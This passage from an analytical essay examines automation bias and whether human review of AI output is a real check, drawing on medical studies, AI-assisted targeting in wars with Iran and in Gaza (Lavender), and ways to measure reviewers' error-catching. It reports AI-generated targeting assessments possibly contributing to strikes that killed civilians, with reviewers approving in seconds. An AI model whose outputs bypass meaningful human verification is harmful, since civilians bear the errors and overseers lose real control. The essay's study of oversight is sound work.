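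Experienced people are better at resisting wrong suggestions from an AI, but they still often follow them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 46% right.

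*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six cases and a chatbot's advice on each. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For half of the doctors, the experimenters planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. That group scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, but it does show that 20 hours was not enough to make the doctors reliable at catching errors. The sample is small, and the trial appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

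Explanations only sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. A highlighted route through a hard maze does that, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall. In a military system, a link from each claim to the sensor reading behind it would serve the same purpose, while a paragraph of confident prose about why a track is hostile would not.

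Changing the order of work may help more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think first, for instance by answering before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. A warning centre could do the same by having an officer record a judgement from the separate sensor readings before the AI's score appears. This would take perhaps 30 seconds, which is a serious delay if the threat is a submarine-launched missile, but the Patriot case shows the danger of starting from the machine's label.

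### A thousand targets in a day

In conventional war, the time pressure often comes from commanders, who can choose to relax it. Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude and the Maven system helped to produce about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

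No headquarters would have one person review all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, at 86 seconds each. At 20 minutes per target, the review would take 333 hours of work. Finishing it in a day would require 14 people at any one time, or 42 in eight-hour shifts, and Central Command could find that many. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim in the book *Project Maven* that the program can now support 5,000 targets in a day. That would require about 70 reviewers at a time, or 210 in shifts, and it would be harder to find that many with the right skills.

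So the figure of 1,000 does not show that the review was careless. Some of the targets may have been fixed sites that analysts had studied for years, and the software only put them in order. Others may have been new, and reviewers may have had time to read only the AI's summary. A Pentagon official has said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that statement covers only who has the authority to decide. There are no public figures for how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many targets they rejected.

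A failed review can have very serious consequences. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi attributes it to relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Old or mistaken information about a building can mislead a human planner just as easily, and 20 minutes of review will not reveal the mistake if the reviewer consults the same file that the AI used.

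According to the Cipher Brief's article, someone reviewing a list produced this way can realistically check whether the targets look like the kind he would expect and catch errors that no person would make. He cannot confirm that the AI's reasoning was sound, because he has no time to read all the intelligence it drew on. The article compares this with a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code written by engineers in China into Pentagon systems, often without understanding it. The escorts had the authority to refuse, and probably the time, but they lacked the skill a reviewer needs to make any use of independent information.

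### Lavender

The most detailed allegations of a failed review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's markings were wrong.

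The Israeli army denied this in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

The army and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender marked people as suspects. Their accounts of the review may both be true, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Six anonymous witnesses with similar stories are serious evidence, but outsiders cannot question them or see the system's logs, which the army has but has not released.

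Amoroso and colleagues treat the 10% error rate as known and conclude that Israel breached the law of war. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure comes from the same anonymous officers. Their analysis of the pressure on reviewers is more useful. One source in the magazines' earlier reporting, on a related system called Gospel, said that staff believed superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who overrides the machine takes the blame if he is wrong, while one who goes along with it can blame the machine, which gives officers a strong reason to approve.

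If the officers' account is accurate, the check had almost no chance of working. Confirming that a target is male only catches cases where the machine has marked a woman, so it would miss a civilian man with the same name as a fighter.

### When the machine is the better judge

People would not necessarily do better without the machine. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computerised combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew, who believed they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. If they had trusted the computer more, they might not have shot the airliner down.

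In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than the standard method, without a significant rise in false alarms and with 44% less reading work. Radiologists have followed bad suggestions in this same task, but a tool that misleads doctors badly when it is wrong can still improve their results overall if it is seldom wrong.

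Suppose reviewers working alone misidentify 10% of targets, and an AI misidentifies 5%. If the reviewers approve everything the AI proposes, the error rate falls to 5%, but the improvement comes entirely from the AI and the human check adds nothing.

This is the strongest case for machine aid, but it depends partly on volume. A headquarters that strikes 100 targets a day with a 10% error rate makes 10 mistakes a day. If an AI halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, the headquarters makes 50. Its commander can truthfully report that the error rate has halved, even though five times as many people are killed by mistake.

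The case also depends on knowing that the machine's error rate really is 5%. Hernström and colleagues could measure accuracy because biopsies and later examinations reveal who had cancer. After an air strike, the evidence is often under rubble, and the people best placed to identify the dead may be on the other side. Accuracy is even harder to measure in nuclear warning, because there has never been a real attack to learn from. The case for AI there is stronger in narrower jobs whose results engineers can check. Agahi mentions software that compares a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or that spots odd readings from a failing sensor. The second kind of tool might have identified the faulty chip on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody sounded an alert.

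The Cipher Brief's article makes a different argument for removing people, that an enemy without human review will act faster. This is persuasive in cyber defence, where an attacker may exploit a flaw within hours. It is much weaker when the target is a building, such as a school, that will still be there tomorrow, or when a survivable nuclear force can respond hours later. The article sensibly concludes that where a reviewer can't meaningfully verify a decision, commanders should either slow the system down until the reviewer can, or admit that the decision is autonomous and control it accordingly.

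### Counting refusals

Commanders can assess whether human review is a real check by comparing how many targets reviewers reject with how many errors the tool makes in tests. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject five, they have caught at most five of the errors, even if official procedure requires human judgement. A low rejection rate may mean that the tool is very accurate, but if tests show that it makes many more errors than reviewers reject, they are missing most of them.

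A headquarters can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding targets known to be wrong, such as a mislabeled clinic, to a practice list. If reviewers reject 45 out of 50, they catch roughly 90% of errors of that kind. If they reject 45 when they have 20 minutes per target and 12 when they have 90 seconds, the commander knows how many more errors they miss at the faster tempo. Warning crews need drills with realistic attacks as well as false alarms, or an officer could pass every drill by dismissing every warning.

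Such drills have to run on equipment not connected to the live system. The November 1979 alarm began as a simulated attack, and NORAD afterwards built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs to keep later simulations off the real screens.
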